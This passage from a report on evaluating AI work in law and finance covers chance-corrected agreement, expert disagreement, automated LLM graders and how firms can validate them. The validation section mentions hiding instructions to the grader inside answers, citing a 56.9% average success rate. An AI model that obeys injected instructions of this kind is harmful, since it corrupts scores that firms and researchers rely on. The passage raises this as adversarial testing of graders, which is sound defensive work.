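They agree on 80 of the 100. But each officer passes 70% of the criteria, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Both would pass a criterion 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

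*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything passes. Two graders who each pass 95% of criteria at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be 0. The 93.9% agreement reported for PRBench is not corrected for chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply similar corrections when there are more than two graders.

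### Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree because a criterion is vague, because one of them made a mistake, or because they hold different professional opinions. After rewriting a vague criterion, they should test the new wording on memos none of them has scored. Simpler scales also help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research reports on general topics, switching from three possible marks to yes or no raised agreement between people and automated graders by about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from lost information, since a yes-or-no mark can't show that an answer was half right.

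If one expert made a mistake, the firm should correct the score but keep the original, because it shows how often experts slip.

The remaining disagreements are real differences of professional opinion. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners scored 15 answers under the official grading rules. On two of the three questions they mostly agreed, with an alpha of 0.75. On the third, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the case. The rules don't cover such answers. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the other gave them 1 or 2. This question lowered the alpha for all 15 answers to 0.36.

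Averaging those scores would give about 5 points, which none of the examiners thought was right. A law firm can settle such a disagreement for its own evaluation set by having a senior partner decide how much a missing citation matters. A public set has to serve people on both sides of the disagreement, so it should accept either score or leave the question out.

Automated graders may hide this kind of disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 AI models grade the same 15 answers, and 22 of the models gave the disputed answers scores at or near the majority's. None reproduced the stricter examiner's scores. A developer who picks the grader that agrees best with most experts will therefore tend to get the majority's opinion, with no sign that a competent examiner would have failed the answer.

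### How much experts agree in practice

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading legal answers. In a 1968 study it cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Another German study found that a point scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 to 2.94 points. Nagl is the sole author and used AI models to find sources and draft text, though he says he read the sources himself.

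Experts agree more when they apply detailed yes-or-no criteria. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of US attorneys agreed on 83.4% of criteria for legal research answers, with a kappa of 0.64. The highest figure comes from *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test based on reports in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. Two more experts in the same field re-marked 1,127 judgements, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. Many ProfBench criteria require only that a report state a particular point, and reviewers had marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The kappa of 0.91 covers all four fields, so agreement in finance alone may differ.

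As with PRBench, high agreement on individual criteria doesn't show that a rubric contains the right ones.

### Automated graders on legal work

Drozdov and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Vals AI, tested three models as possible graders before choosing one. Three attorneys and the three models scored 341 criteria on 45 answers, and the attorneys' majority vote counted as correct. The first two columns below come from the study, and the last two are calculated from its figures.

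| Grader | Agreement with majority | Kappa | Failed criteria wrongly passed | Passed criteria wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.72 | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 0.73 | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.71 | 10% | 15% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini have the same raw agreement with attorneys, but GPT-5.4 passed almost twice as many of the criteria that attorneys marked as failed. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its overall pass rate was closest to the attorneys', which is sensible for comparing systems. A law firm deciding whether a tool is safe enough to use might prefer Gemini, because a wrong pass can hide a bad answer.

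The attorneys marked only about 110 of the 341 criteria as failed, so the wrong-pass rates are uncertain. For GPT-5.4, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 25%, and it would be wider if it accounted for many criteria coming from the same answers.

The published figures don't show that GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys more than they agreed with each other. All three graders have higher agreement rates than the attorneys' 83.4%, but the graders were compared with the attorneys' majority view, while the attorneys were compared with each other. An agreement rate of 83.4% between pairs of attorneys implies that all three agreed on about 75% of the criteria. GPT-5.4's average agreement with individual attorneys could then be anywhere from 79% to 88%, depending on whether its errors fell on criteria where the attorneys were unanimous or split.

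Legal Research Bench counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources check out. On that measure, GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the attorneys' on 86.7% of answers, slightly below the 87.9% rate at which attorneys agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of the 413 questions completely right by this standard.

Other legal studies give mixed results. On LexRubric, Chen and colleagues compared their grader, Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts on 50 questions. According to Nagl, the kappa for individual criteria was 0.59. When Chen's team tried three other graders, the ranking of the 18 tested models stayed much the same. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one grader's biases, but all four graders could still miss the same errors.

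*BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning that Nagl co-wrote, uses an automated grader to score each answer on ten dimensions against a reference solution. The grader's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders, but the kappa for agreement on passing or failing was only 0.60. Correlation can be high despite a consistent error. If a grader gave every answer three points more than the humans did, the correlation would be perfect, but some failing answers would pass.

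*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) points to one cause of wrong passes, which is that the automated graders sometimes treated similar but different legal concepts as the same. Lawyers applied a stricter standard. In the shop owner's brief, such a grader might not distinguish a court that excused a late notice from one that found the notice was not late.

### ProfBench and GDPval

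ProfBench tests graders for favouritism as well as accuracy. Its experts marked answers from three models, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. For each model, Wang and colleagues subtracted the experts' pass rate from the grader's. The bias index is the largest difference minus the smallest. If a grader passed 8 percentage points more of o3's criteria than the experts did, but only 2 points more for the other two models, the index would be 6. A grader that was 10 points too generous to all three would have an index of 0, so the index does not detect general leniency.

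The overall score is an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, minus the bias index. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 78.2%. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, scored 1.5 points lower and cost $0.50 to run on the whole test, compared with $41.46 for Gemini. More reasoning generally brought a grader closer to the experts but also made it more biased, particularly towards o3. These models are all from 2025, so the method is more useful now than the ranking. If a bank compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, a grader from either company may not be neutral.

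In GDPval (2025), OpenAI mainly used direct comparisons instead of rubrics. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and financial analysts, compared an AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. Two professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time. If there were no ties and each side won half the comparisons, these rates would correspond to kappas of only about 0.42 and 0.32.

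Comparisons may still be better than rubrics for ranking answers. In JudgmentBench, a 2026 study that Nagl describes, practising attorneys judged legal answers written at three levels of quality. Their comparisons put the levels in almost exactly the right order, but their rubric scores barely reflected that order. An automated grader also did slightly better with comparisons. Because the researchers had prompted an AI to write at each level, the differences may have been unusually easy to see. A comparison also can't show whether the better answer is good enough, since one of two credit memos can rank higher even if both leave out the leases.

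### FinAutoRubric: rubrics from expert guidance

Expert-written rubrics are expensive and go out of date. *FinAutoRubric*, published in September 2026 by Lee, Yun and colleagues, several of them at the company LinqAlpha, describes an alternative. Experts write general guidance once, and AI models write the rubrics. The guidance covers what counts as evidence, how to calculate, what to assess and how to divide the points. Some of it goes into the models' instructions, and ordinary software enforces the rest.

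First, AI models sort analysts' questions into 200 types of task and write 1,224 general criteria for them. Experts screen the results and remove duplicate or unnecessary tasks. When a new question arrives, an agent separates the type of task from details such as the company and the period. Software sets a cutoff date so that the rubric can't rely on later information.

GPT-5.6 Sol then researches the correct answer and drafts criteria with expected values, each supported by a cited source or a calculation that the reviewer can repeat. It is never given the answers that the rubric will score. Claude Opus 5, a model from another developer, reviews the draft by reopening the sources and recalculating the values. A final review can change the points, but software requires more than half of them to go to the requested results. In a question about two debt ratios for the retailer QVC, the draft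 gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to the earnings figure used in both. The final review raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the earnings figure to 15. If a rubric fails the checks, the process stops until a person restarts it from the failed stage.

Lee, Yun and colleagues compared the resulting rubrics with expert-written ones on 125 questions from three finance evaluation sets. They used both kinds of rubric to score the same eight AI answers to each question.

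| | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert criteria matched, with the same expected value | 60.8% | 40.7% | 80.8% |
| Best result for another automatic method | 32.5% | 32.9% | 46.4% |
| Average difference from the score under the expert rubric, in points out of 100 | 19.0 | 22.2 | 19.2 |

FinAutoRubric matched far more expert criteria than the other automatic methods did, but scores under its rubrics typically differ from scores under expert rubrics by about 20 points. An answer that scores 75 under the expert rubric might score 55 or 95 under the generated one, so a bank that switched couldn't keep its old pass mark.

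The expert rubrics weren't always right either. Three experienced analysts compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 of the questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgements and the expert one in 21, with seven ties. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained factual errors. One listed two of Intel's revenue lines as falling in 2024 when both had grown, and another had a third-quarter figure for Tesla's fourth quarter. But the analysts worked in-house for the project, so experts from other banks should repeat the comparison.

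The analysts' verdicts also show that raw agreement can be misleading. At least two of the three agreed on 44 of the 45 questions, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.03. If they had chosen at random, with the same overall preference for the generated rubrics, at least two would still have agreed on about 43 questions. All three usually preferred the generated rubrics but hardly agreed on which questions were exceptions. One analyst wanted more credit for each step of a calculation, while another objected to giving points for steps that the question hadn't asked for.

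They also found mistakes that an expert would still need to correct. One rubric gave half of its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, although the question was mostly about how the share price reacted to the appointment. Another allowed a margin of error wide enough to accept a calculation based on the wrong number of days.

The experts' most important job is to set the standard. When FinAutoRubric finds several legitimate definitions of a term, it can accept a different value for each. Unless the bank's guidance specified that debt includes leases, a generated rubric might accept a ratio of 4.0 as well as 5.0. Lee, Yun and colleagues designed the system to let institutions add such rules, but they didn't test it with a second institution's guidance. They also warn that, even with their checks, the system may not interpret an ambiguous question as its author intended.

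### Validating a grader before use

To test an automated grader, a firm should start with answers that experts have scored independently, without seeing the grader's marks. Experts who have seen a grade tend to move towards it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. If the firm uses these answers to adjust the grader's instructions, it should hold back other tasks for the final test, as it would when testing an agent. New answers to the same tasks aren't enough, because the adjustments may work only for those tasks.

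The firm should then count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. If the grader had GPT-5.4's error rates from Legal Research Bench, a system that met 90% of its criteria would score about 82%, and one that met 50% would score about 54%. The grader would still rank the two systems correctly, but it would shrink the gap between them from 40 percentage points to about 29.

Criteria where mistakes do the most harm need their own tests. For the shop owner's brief, these would include the fabricated citation and the missing *Hale v. Irwin*. Experts should plant such errors if the sample contains too few. The 3/*n* rule used for clean audits applies here too, with *n* counting only the answers that deserve to fail on the criterion being tested. If a grader fails all 60 such answers, its wrong-pass rate for that criterion is probably below 5%.

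Nagl also recommends testing a grader with answers designed to fool it. An empty answer or one that only repeats the facts should score close to zero. Padding an answer or hiding instructions to the grader in it shouldn't raise the score, though one study he cites found that hidden instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average. Experts should also include an unusual but correct answer, since a grader may reject a good argument that isn't in the rubric. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested a grader of legal answers in this way.

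Using several graders can reduce the effect of one that is unusually strict or generous. *GPBam* (2026), a test on German public law, uses models from three developers as graders and takes the middle score. This doesn't help if at least two of the models make the same mistake, as the Thai study suggests they might.

The firm has to repeat these tests whenever the grader's model, instructions or rubric changes. Nagl cites a study in which model updates shifted graders' severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. In another study, giving GPT-5 a grading scheme and a sample solution brought it closer to human graders of German law exams, but the same materials made GPT-5.1 less accurate. A firm could therefore end up with a worse grader if it moves to a newer model and keeps its old instructions.

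### Can a grader that matches experts on average replace them?

Suppose the bank tests a grader on 100 credit memos, each scored on 20 criteria. Experts pass 1,400 of the 2,000 criteria and fail 600. Ten of the memos leave out the leases, and the grader wrongly passes all ten on the lease criterion. It matches the experts on everything else.

The grader agrees with the experts on 1,990 of 2,000 judgements, or 99.5%, and its kappa is 0.99. Few pairs of credit officers would agree so closely. But the grader has missed every case of the error that would lead the bank to approve a bad loan. On the lease criterion alone, agreement is 90%, but the kappa is 0. Although kappa corrects for chance agreement, it doesn't reveal this failure if the bank combines all the criteria into one figure.

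A 2025 Polish study that Nagl describes had a similar result. An AI model wrote three judgments for the exam that qualifies people to hear appeals about public contracts. The examining committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An automated grader gave them 85 to 90, even though it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a newer grader might do better.

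The argument for replacing experts with an automated grader is stronger when the task is to compare systems. If the grader makes similar errors on every system, its ranking may still be right, and a cheap grader can score far more answers than experts could. A grader can also help find experts' mistakes. Researchers examined the largest differences between a professor's grades and a model's on US law exams and found that some were due to the professor's errors.

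A bank could therefore use the grader to narrow ten agents down to two, then have credit officers check those two on the disqualifying criteria. The officers need to examine memos that the grader passed, because those contain the errors it missed. In the example, an officer who opened the lease note for 20 of the 100 memos, chosen at random, would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors. If only one memo had left out the leases, the chance would be 20%, so to catch rare errors the officer would have to check nearly all the memos.
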